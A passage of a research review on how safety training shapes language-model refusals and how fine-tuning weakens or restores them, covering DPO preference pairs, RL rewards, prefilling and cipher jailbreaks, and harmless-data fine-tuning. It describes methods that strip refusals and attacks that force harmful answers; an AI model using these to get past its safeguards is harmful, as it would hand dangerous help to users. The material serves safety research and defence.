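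| Disguised harmless requests answered | 88.1% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

After DPO, the 7B model was safer on HarmBench and answered more harmless requests, but it resisted jailbreaks less well. This trade-off was much larger in the 32B Instruct model, where DPO cut refusals of disguised harmful requests from 83.5% to 51.5% and raised answers to disguised harmless ones from 86.9% to 99.6%. A single safety average hides most of these changes. For the 7B model, it rose only from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO.

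How the preference pairs were built may explain the pattern. For many prompts, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, on the principle that a model learns more from a large gap in quality. No one checked, pair by pair, that the larger model's response was also the safer one. With thinking turned off, as it was for the Instruct pairs, Qwen3 32B refuses only 25.7% of the disguised harmful requests in the same test. Many of the preferred responses to such requests therefore probably complied, and DPO would have made Olmo more likely to comply too. On plain requests, the larger model is more likely than the smaller one to refuse, which would fit the improvement on HarmBench.

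#### Why the Think branch is less safe

After RL, the Think model's unsafe rate was 3.7 points above the Instruct model's on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points above it on AILuminate. One possible cause is the reasoning itself, which can apparently make a model a little less safe without any change in training. Latif and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models, which can answer with thinking on or off using the same weights. Turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, though the increase in the largest could be due to chance.

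The training responses are another possible cause. Ettinger and colleagues generated the Think branch's safety answers with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and the filters they describe for those answers check for problems such as broken formatting and repetition. If R1 complied with a harmful request, its answer could have stayed in the data for the model to imitate. After SFT, the 7B Think model refused 23.4% of disguised harmful requests and the Instruct model refused 80.9%, although their safety prompts came from the same three sets. The number of safety prompts is clearly a poor predictor of how much refusal a model will learn from them. But the Instruct model also had the extra round of SFT, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of R1's answers alone.

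Further RL unexpectedly raised the 32B Think model's safety average from 68.8 to 83.6, although none of the RL data was labelled as safety data. The first release trained for 750 RL steps, and a later one, Olmo 3.1, continued on the same data to 2,300. Between the two releases, refusals of disguised harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while answers to disguised harmless ones fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

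The longer run may have made the model more cautious because of the Tülu 3 prompts in its chat portion. A language model scored many of the chat responses by comparing them with a reference answer, and for a harmful request the reference answer could be a refusal. Even a few hundred such prompts might have an effect over several passes. Nobody has tested this by removing them, and there could be some other cause.

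### Reinforcement learning without refusal examples

Ettinger and colleagues also trained 7B models called RL-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. These are the closest thing in the Olmo family to a chat model trained without refusal examples. But the base model's midtraining included instruction data and reasoning traces, which may have contained refusals.

There are separate models for mathematics, code, exact instructions and general chat, and a fifth trained on a mix of all four.

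| RL-Zero model | What earned a reward | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions | Meeting every checkable constraint | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Mix | All four kinds of reward | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | Passing test cases | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | The correct final answer | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General chat | A high score from a judge model | 55.7% | 59.3% |
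| Base model, for comparison | No RL | 39.0% | 35.4% |

All five started from the same weights, so the 45-point spread on both tests comes from the RL stage, whether from its prompts, its rewards, the prompt format or chance differences between runs.

The general chat result is the easiest to explain. The judge's instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and detail as criteria, and do not mention harm. A refusal will usually score badly on those criteria. The judge might still favour a refusal without being instructed to, or because the reference answer is one, but overall this reward encourages the model to fulfil requests. By SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counts fulfilment differently, the model fulfilled 89.0% of requests, compared with 55.4% for the base model.

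The low rate for exact instructions is more puzzling. Its reward comes from simple programs that check, for example, whether a response has the right length or avoids a forbidden word, not whether it does what the user wanted. A model could get the full reward for a vague paragraph of the right length, which would give no harmful help even if the user had asked how to make a weapon. It could also get the full reward for a refusal of the right length, so this reward doesn't penalize the refusals that the base model already had.

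A vague model should be equally unhelpful with harmless requests, whereas a model that has kept or strengthened the base model's refusals should decline mainly the harmful ones. Latif and colleagues recorded only whether the answers gave harmful help, so their figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

Simpler causes may also explain why the mathematics and code models fulfil few harmful requests. Training only on maths problems could lead a model to treat any request as a maths problem. Each domain also had its own simple prompt format in training, and a model may behave oddly when a harmful request uses a different format.

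On AILuminate, the instruction-following model had an unsafe rate of 13.9%, about the same as Think SFT's 13.8%, even though it was trained without any of Think SFT's 89,642 safety prompts. So a low unsafe rate doesn't require explicit refusal examples. Refusal might still require them, and someone would need to read the responses to find out.

### How preference pairs can teach compliance

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared the 7B model of OLMo 2, the previous generation, before and after DPO, and traced harmful answers back to particular preference pairs. Their study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

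The model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) had learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. For example, when asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model refuses and the DPO model writes it. Without the word limit, both refuse. The 32B model showed this behaviour more strongly.

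To find the pairs responsible, the researchers used Grok 4 to write 150 harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. They fed both responses back through the SFT model, averaged its activations over each response, and took the difference. The average of those differences is the probe:

$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\Big[\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_i, y_i^{\text{DPO}}) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_i, y_i^{\text{SFT}})\Big]$$

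Here $\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x,y)$ is the average activation for response $y$ to request $x$. The probe points from refusing towards complying with this type of request. Each preference pair $j$ gets a vector of the same kind, from its rejected response to its preferred one, and a score for how closely that vector lines up with the probe:

$$s_j = \cos\!\big(\mathbf{p},\; \bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_j, y_j^{+}) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_j, y_j^{-})\big)$$

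The highest-scoring pairs were mostly harmful or explicit requests where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. One asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response was the refusal, sometimes an absurd one, such as declining to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. The dataset trained for both refusal and compliance, with no consistent line between them.

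A high score means only that a pair resembles the behaviour, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They then measured harmful responses to 120 requests from real chat logs, each with a formatting instruction.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
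| Remove all responses from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing 8% of the preference pairs eliminated most of the harmful responses seen after ordinary DPO, without hurting the model's mathematics, instruction following or handling of XSTest's harmless prompts. Swapping the labels instead reduced harmful responses further but slightly lowered the maths score.

Two other methods ranked the pairs using a judge model that compared toxicity or using gradients. Both did worse than the probe when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but better at the smallest number tested. The probe's clearer advantage is its cost of about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

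This evidence is stronger than that from most attribution studies because it includes retraining. However, it concerns one narrow behaviour, and more than a third of that behaviour remained after the filtering. Removing four source models also changes a lot of other data, so the 84% may not be due only to those models' compliant answers.

The DPO loss helps explain how such pairs can undo earlier training. Its gradient pushes the model in the direction

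$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

At the start of DPO, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so both log-ratios are zero and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ for every pair. Pairs with compliance as the preferred response therefore start with the same weight as pairs with refusal as the preferred response, however firmly SFT taught the model to refuse. If the first kind outnumbers the second for some type of request, the model will tend to become more compliant on requests of that type.

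Preference tuning can weaken refusals even when the preference pairs have no safety purpose. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, DPO on general helpfulness data did this, by an amount that depended on the text used at the end of pretraining.

### Does the training method matter as well as the data?

Each training stage of a released model uses different examples, so comparing stages mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tries to separate the two effects by training Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways on the same 20,000 prompts, 16,000 from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails.

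The first method was ordinary SFT. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, added reasoning written by a stronger model before each answer. The third, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), combines SFT with training the model to prefer one response over another. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

In all three model families, the refusal directions computed for the SFT and ORPO models were more similar to each other than either was to the direction for the reasoning-augmented SFT model. Training on reasoning seems to change how a model represents the decision to refuse, even when the requests are the same.

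They also looked for the parts of each model that caused refusals, by copying one part's activity from one run into another and measuring the effect. After ordinary SFT, the largest effect in Llama came from an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many of the layers that process each token separately. The pattern differed in Gemma and Qwen, so the training method alone doesn't determine which parts cause refusals.

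The attacks that worked also varied by model and training method. Llama and Gemma were most vulnerable to role-play and similar jailbreaks after ordinary SFT, and the other two methods reduced that vulnerability. Qwen resisted those attacks under all three methods but was vulnerable to requests written in a simple cipher or without vowels. Each type of attack had only 60 prompts, so small differences between methods don't mean much, and the experiment doesn't show that the internal changes caused the vulnerabilities.

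The training data also differed slightly. The reasoning version included a stronger model's thoughts about each request, which added information about what counts as harmful, and ORPO used rejected responses that the SFT models were not trained on. The experiment therefore varied the method together with the kind of data it requires.

A model trained on reasoning may still reason badly or not at all. Gemma produced written reasoning in all the published examples, while Llama often skipped it for direct harmful requests. In one case, Llama's reasoning about a disguised request for misinformation concluded that the request was safe, and the model complied.

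### Rewarding safety directly

Reinforcement learning lets a developer reward safe behaviour directly, but a model can satisfy a pure safety reward by refusing everything. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that can supply such a reward, therefore also describes a version of the reward that encourages helpfulness and discourages needless refusals.

Latif and colleagues tried a balanced reward on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model with weak safety. Claude Opus 4.8 graded each response from 1 to 5. For a harmful request, a grade of 1 meant no harmful help, and the reward was

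$$0.75\cdot\frac{5-g_{\text{answer}}}{4} + 0.25\cdot\frac{5-g_{\text{reasoning}}}{4}$$

For a harmless request, the reward was $(g_{\text{help}}-1)/4$, so a refusal earned nothing. A response with no final answer also earned nothing. If a model refused a harmful request (grade 1) but worked out half of the harmful answer in its reasoning (grade 3), it would earn 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

They trained on 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests with GRPO, a common RL method that Ettinger and colleagues also built on. The unsafe rate on 200 new harmful requests did not measurably change (15.4% before training, 15.2% after). Accuracy on 200 maths problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%.

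GRPO's way of learning suggests one reason for the failure. The model writes a group of responses to the same request, here eight, and training favours those that score above the group's average:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\text{sd}(r) + 10^{-4}}$$

If all eight responses are refusals with a reward of 1, then $r_k - \bar{r} = 0$ for each, and the model learns nothing from that request. The starting model answered 583 of the 800 harmful requests safely in a single trial, so many groups may have had little or no variation in reward.

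The training setup probably made this worse, because every training prompt included a system message telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and the final test did not. The researchers added the message so that the model would produce enough safe responses to learn from. But when a model refuses because of the message, training does little to teach it to refuse when the message is absent. GRPO reached a higher average training reward than the alternatives in the paper but improved the least on the test.

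One of those alternatives tries random changes to the model's weights, moves towards those that earn more reward, and keeps pulling the weights back towards their starting values. With the same reward and system message but only 30 training requests, it lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9%, so the system message doesn't rule out learning. This method and GRPO used different data and amounts of sampling, and each was run only once, so the comparison doesn't show that GRPO is a bad way to teach refusal in general.

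### What closed laboratories disclose

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a training method with two stages. In the first, a model trained to be helpful answers harmful requests, then criticises and rewrites its answers using a list of written principles. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers teaches it to respond that way from the start. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of responses against the principles, and those comparisons provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Models produce most of the refusal examples and preference labels that people would otherwise create by hand, though people still write the principles.

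OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) teaches reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules. First, a model that can see the relevant rules writes reasoning and an answer for each request. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes a new model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it has to recall the rules. Next, OpenAI trains the model with RL, using rewards from a judge that can see the rules. Both SFT and RL therefore use explicit safety data, and the refusals in the data come with reasons.

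Both papers describe methods, but neither describes the training mix of a current product. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish safety test results in system cards or similar reports, but not the proportions of refusal examples, contrastive examples, safety preference pairs and safety rewards used in training. Nobody outside these companies can repeat the stage-by-stage comparison that Olmo 3 allows, or determine how much of a commercial model's refusal behaviour comes from SFT and how much from RL.

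Testing finished products doesn't fill the gap, partly because some apparent refusals happen outside the model. Latif and colleagues sent the 1,200 AILuminate requests to GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API. OpenAI blocked 96 of them, and another 115 came back empty. The researchers counted all 211 as safe, which gave an unsafe rate of 2.5%. The rate was 3.0% among the responses that contained text.

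## What further fine-tuning erases and what restores it

When companies fine-tune a released chat model for tasks such as summarising documents or writing database queries, the model may refuse less. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could remove most refusals from Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning still seriously damaged refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, but both models date from 2024, so the result may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

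Refusals are easy to erase, which might suggest that they came from very little data. Benign fine-tuning is the better test of that idea, because its data has no harmful content and so no examples of answering harmful requests.

### Harmless data weakens refusals too

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* also trained both models on ordinary instruction data and tested them on 330 harmful requests. One pass over Alpaca raised the rate of unsafe responses from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, another instruction dataset, did slightly less damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made safety worse, but extra passes over the data did not always.

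Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable to further fine-tuning than other refusals, in both models and with every dataset. The developers' safety data may have covered those subjects less well, or the difference may go back to pretraining, but the paper does not establish which.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some harmless examples do more damage than others. They scored each example by its gradient, which describes how a training step on that example would change the model's weights. A small step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by about $\eta\,\langle g(z), g(z')\rangle$, so two examples with similar gradients teach similar things. The score was

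$$\text{score}(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

where $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient for a few harmful answers and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for safe answers to the same requests. A second method ignored gradients and compared the model's internal activations. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful help on AdvBench after fine-tuning on each selection from Alpaca.

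| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% |
| 100 examples with the most similar activations | 71.0% |
| 100 examples with the highest gradient score | 66.5% |
| 100 examples with the lowest gradient score | 3.8% |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6% |

Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples gave an unsafe rate of 39.4%, and 100 random maths examples gave 56.3%. He and colleagues also took 100 random examples, kept the requests the same, and rewrote the responses as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. This raised the unsafe rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the format of an answer can evidently damage safety more than its subject does.

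The examples with the most similar activations, selected using Llama 2, also weakened Llama 3 8B more than random ones did (57.0% against 25.9%). The gap was smaller in Gemma 7B (49.3% against 34.2%).

Fine-tuning on maths data does not always make a model much less safe. Llama 2 had an unsafe rate of 41.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K problems, with large differences between runs. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of only 3.3% for the same model fine-tuned on GSM8K with smaller steps and larger batches. The two groups used different harmful requests and judges, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

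Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They also compared high-scoring, low-scoring and random sets of harmless examples, and all three broke safety to a similar degree. In the worst case, 100 harmless examples raised a model's unsafe rate from near zero to 85.7%. One possible explanation is that some of their models had weaker refusals to begin with, which any fine-tuning could dislodge. He and colleagues showed that a small part of a dataset can cause most of the damage, but not that removing this part will always make the rest safe.

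### SafeTulu

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a whole post-training dataset. They scored all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 SFT mix, removed the worst 20%, and called the remainder SafeTulu.

Storing a full gradient for every example would take far too much space. The researchers therefore used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, kept only the gradients from its last four blocks of layers, and compressed each layer's gradient into two short vectors, $u$ and $v$. The similarity of two examples is then

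$$s(x,t) = \sum_{\ell} \big(u_\ell^{x}\cdot u_\ell^{t}\big)\big(v_\ell^{x}\cdot v_\ell^{t}\big)$$

with one term for each layer $\ell$. This takes 64 numbers per layer, and scoring needs only simple products. Computing the gradients for the whole mix took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. The researchers compared each example with clusters of 43,469 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset, and removed those with the highest similarity.

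They then trained four models on each version of the data and attacked them with machine-optimised strings.

| Attack success rate | Full mix | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge model | 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
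| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's reported reduction of up to 22% is relative. For Qwen the fall was 10.7 percentage points, and the model still gave a good deal of harmful help. A judge that looked for unsafe content made almost no difference in the three small models, so the useful signal wasn't visible in the text. A second attack, which spreads a harmful goal over several innocent-looking questions, also had its lowest success rate with SafeTulu, although the improvement was only 3 to 7 points. The models didn't consistently refuse more harmless requests, so general caution is a poor explanation for the gains.

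In Llama 3.2 1B, removing 20% of the data mix lowered the attack success rate from 38.0% to 30.3%, but with 40% removed the rate was 39.0%.

#### What the filter removed

Surprisingly, the filter removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, or roughly 40,000 of the 100,000 safety examples in the two datasets. One possible reason is that a refusal of a harmful request shares a subject with an unsafe answer to it, which could make their gradients similar. The filter may also have caught many of the datasets' contrastive examples. Even so, the models became safer after losing this data.

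Outside the safety data, the filter more often removed examples with these features:

- failed attempts to run Python code, in one of the maths datasets;
- simple requests to write a Python function;
- word problems that carry quantities through a series of short steps;
- English conversations, in the two multilingual collections.

It tended to keep longer derivations with explicit algebra. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach the model to comply immediately, but they describe these patterns as only suggestive. Testing this properly would mean removing just one of these kinds of example and training again.

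SafeTulu also doesn't quite measure the loss of existing refusals, because the paper doesn't specify whether training started from base models or from chat models that already refused. If it started from base models, the filter would have helped the safety examples teach refusal instead of preserving refusals the models already had.

### The first few tokens

Why would a list do so much damage? Qi and colleagues proposed an explanation that covers this and several other weaknesses. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. The probability of harmful help is then a product:

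$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

In a hypothetical example, safety training lowers the first factor from 0.6 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.5. The rate of harmful help, which is the product of the two factors, falls from 30% to 0.05%. If later training restores the first factor to 0.6, the rate returns to 30%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the harmful subject.

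Refusals are largely uniform. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* found that 478 of 480 refusals by Llama 3 8B Instruct under six kinds of attack came within the first five tokens.

Qi and colleagues then gave base models the beginning of a refusal and let them continue. Without this opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful help with 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening reduced the Gemma 7B base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had evidently taught these models how to continue a refusal, but they mostly lacked the tendency to start one.

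The researchers also compared the predictions of chat and base models at every position in a harmful answer. The two disagreed most over the first few tokens. This is limited evidence that safety training acts mainly on the opening, because later words in any text are easier to predict from what comes before, which leaves the models less room to disagree. In a more direct test, they forced Llama 2 7B Chat to begin with part of a harmful answer. It then gave harmful help 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after forty. A harmful opening therefore defeats many refusals, but the model still avoided giving harmful help 43% of the time after forty tokens, so its safety training must affect more than the opening.

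#### Training that reaches further

One remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which the response often starts with part of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part. After this training, attacks that forced the response to begin with forty harmful tokens succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%.

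*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* goes further and trains the model to switch to a refusal at every position in a harmful answer. In Llama 3 70B, the average attack success rate was 8.8% with this method, compared with 70.6% with ordinary safety training. An attack that removes the chat format succeeded 4.0% of the time against this method and 25.0% of the time against Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.

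Preference training can have a similar effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference pairs in stages. In total, the resulting models suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as strongly as models trained with standard DPO. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

#### Protecting the opening

If the opening matters most, a developer could protect it during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tried this by multiplying the gradient for each token by a weight:

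$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as a token becomes more likely than it was in that model. When a token has become 2.7 times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio is 1. The weight is then 0.24 for the second to fifth tokens, where $\beta_t = 2$. For later tokens, where $\beta_t = 0.1$, it is 0.95, so training can still change them almost freely.

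The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on two harmless tasks, summarising conversations and writing database queries. They also tested a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

| Fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B Chat | Unsafe rate after summarising | Unsafe rate after database queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.3% |
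| Protected opening | 23.1% | 2.0% |
| Protected opening, with warm-up | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary, after training on recovery examples | 2.1% | 3.8% |

Nearly all the benefit for summarising came from the warm-up, and protecting the opening had almost no effect by itself. Either method was enough for database queries. The models learned their new tasks about equally well in every case.

Qi and colleagues explain why the early steps of fine-tuning do so much damage. Chat models learn to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples for these tasks go straight to the answer. The model therefore gives the example's first token a very low probability, which produces a very large gradient, and the resulting change also disrupts refusals. Ten steps of ordinary training on summaries raised the unsafe rate to 22.1%, and a full run of more than 600 steps raised it only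 to 25.5%. This would also explain why He and colleagues' numbered lists did so much harm.

Harmful fine-tuning was much harder to resist. A warm-up alone gave no protection against training on harmful answers, but adding a protected opening blocked most of the damage. Models can therefore lose refusals in more than one way, and a method that prevents one kind of loss may have no effect on another.

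### Restoring refusals

A small amount of safety data can make a large difference to a model that refuses too little. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, worked with five reasoning models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. They gathered about 41,000 harmful requests and had R1 reason about each one using a written safety policy. GPT-4o then graded the reasoning and answers. 2,368 examples got full marks on every criterion, and the researchers cut those to 1,000, balanced across subjects and sources.

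The table shows the share of safe responses across four tests, before and after five passes over the 1,000 examples. The ordinary chat models come from the same families.

| Model | Ordinary chat model | Reasoning model | Reasoning model after STAR-1 | Change in reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% | −1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% | −1.1 |
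| Qwen 2.5 14B | 86.5% | 64.5% | 95.6% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.1% | +1.3 |

Wang and colleagues filtered a much larger set to get these examples, so the work involved was greater than the low number suggests. It's also unclear whether "restoring" is the right word, because the comparison with ordinary chat models doesn't show that the reasoning models ever had the same refusals. If the reasoning models came from base models, STAR-1 taught them to refuse more reliably for the first time.

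Developers can also add safety examples during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which examples to add. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with 50 to 1,000 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests worked better than safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals or ordinary help. The main experiment therefore compared random examples with refusals spread evenly over categories of harm.

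| Safety examples added | Harmfulness (0–4), random examples | Harmfulness (0–4), balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Selecting examples carefully helped most at around 150 examples, under 1% of the mix, and made little difference at 500 or more. The paper presents careful selection as a way to prevent forgetting but names the model only as LLaMA 2 7B. If that means the base version, the model had no trained refusals to forget.

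Guo and colleagues started with models that refused, broke the refusals by fine-tuning on harmless data, and found that a few safety examples restored them. They conclude that the model still recognised harmful requests. That may be right, but quick recovery doesn't show that anything from the earlier safety training survived, because a few hundred examples can also teach refusal to a base model with no safety training. A better test is to compare how many examples a model needs to reach some refusal rate the first time with how many it needs to return to it. If it needs 500 at first and only 100 later, relearning takes 80% fewer examples. None of these experiments includes that comparison.

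### Does easily erased mean learned from little data?

The argument from fragility to origin assumes that more training data would have made the behaviour harder to remove. A simple model gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a chat model refuses with probability $p = \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ measures how far refusing is ahead of complying. The loss on a refusal example is $-\log p$, and its pull on the margin is

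$$-\frac{d}{dm}\big(-\log \sigma(m)\big) = 1 - p$$

Once the model refuses 99% of the time, with a margin of about 4.6, each new refusal example raises the margin only a fiftieth as much as it did at 50%. The margin then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so ten times as many add only about 2.3. Later training that lowers the margin by 10 would undo the refusals with either the small dataset or the large one. More varied examples would still help the model refuse more kinds of request, but similar ones would barely raise the margin on requests it already refuses.

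The experiments also show that the fragility of a model's refusals is weak evidence of how many examples it learned them from. Llama 2 7B Chat kept or lost its refusals depending on whether fine-tuning included ten warm-up steps, although the refusals had the same origin each time. SafeLM and the experiment that changed the last 500 million tokens of pretraining showed that models with similar refusal data can differ in how long their refusals last. Meta put extensive work into Llama 2's safety training, yet fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples could still undo much of it. Fragility has at least three other possible interpretations.

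#### A thin switch over inherited recognition

On this reading, pretraining teaches the model to recognise harmful requests, post-training only connects that recognition to refusal, and further fine-tuning breaks the connection. Base models continue safely after the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", and some models learned to refuse when trained on responses without the requests. Both findings fit this account.

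Guo and colleagues looked for the switch inside a model. At each layer $\ell$, they translated the activation just before the response into scores for possible first tokens, and took the highest score of any refusal token, $r_\ell(x)$, and the highest score of any compliance token, $c_\ell(x)$. The difference shows which is ahead:

$$\text{margin}_\ell(x) = r_\ell(x) - c_\ell(x)$$

Before fine-tuning, the refusal score was higher than the compliance score in the late layers, so the model refused. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Copying activations between the two versions of the model showed that the outcome changed mainly at the final layer. Starting the response with a refusal phrase halved the unsafe rate without retraining.

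*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model can still recognize harmful content while writing it. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a response, the model's activations at the marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation became clearer as the response got longer.

These results are good evidence that recognition survives fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it came from pretraining, because most of the models had already received safety training that could have strengthened it.

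#### Competition with compliance training

Fine-tuning may also reduce refusals by teaching a model to comply, as Bianchi and colleagues argued about general instruction data. Some preference data rewards compliance more directly. This explanation fits the result from Guo and colleagues' model at least as well as the previous one, because the model's refusal score survived but compliance overtook it. The same is true of the damage from lists and SafeTulu's tendency to remove short, direct answers.

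Guo and colleagues reject one version of this explanation, in which only a few examples conflict with safety, because their low-conflict examples did as much damage as the others. But those examples also answered requests, so they could still have taught compliance in a way that the gradient score didn't measure.

#### Ordinary forgetting

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on something new, and they may lose refusal in the same way. The best evidence is the effect of warm-up, which changed only the size of the first steps and left the examples and the safety training the same. The extra damage from large steps and small batches also supports this explanation.

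Other abilities survive this fine-tuning much better than refusals do. In Guo and colleagues' control, a model fine-tuned to answer science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after similar training. This difference is the usual objection to explaining the loss of refusals as forgetting. However, forgetting would produce the same difference, because harmless instruction data contains many examples of answering questions and almost none of refusing.

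A fairer test would be to fine-tune the same chat model on encyclopaedia articles, which contain no requests or answers, changing its weights by as much as fine-tuning on Alpaca does. Forgetting would be the better explanation if refusals fell as far as they do with Alpaca, but if most refusals remained, Alpaca's helpful answers would be the more likely cause.
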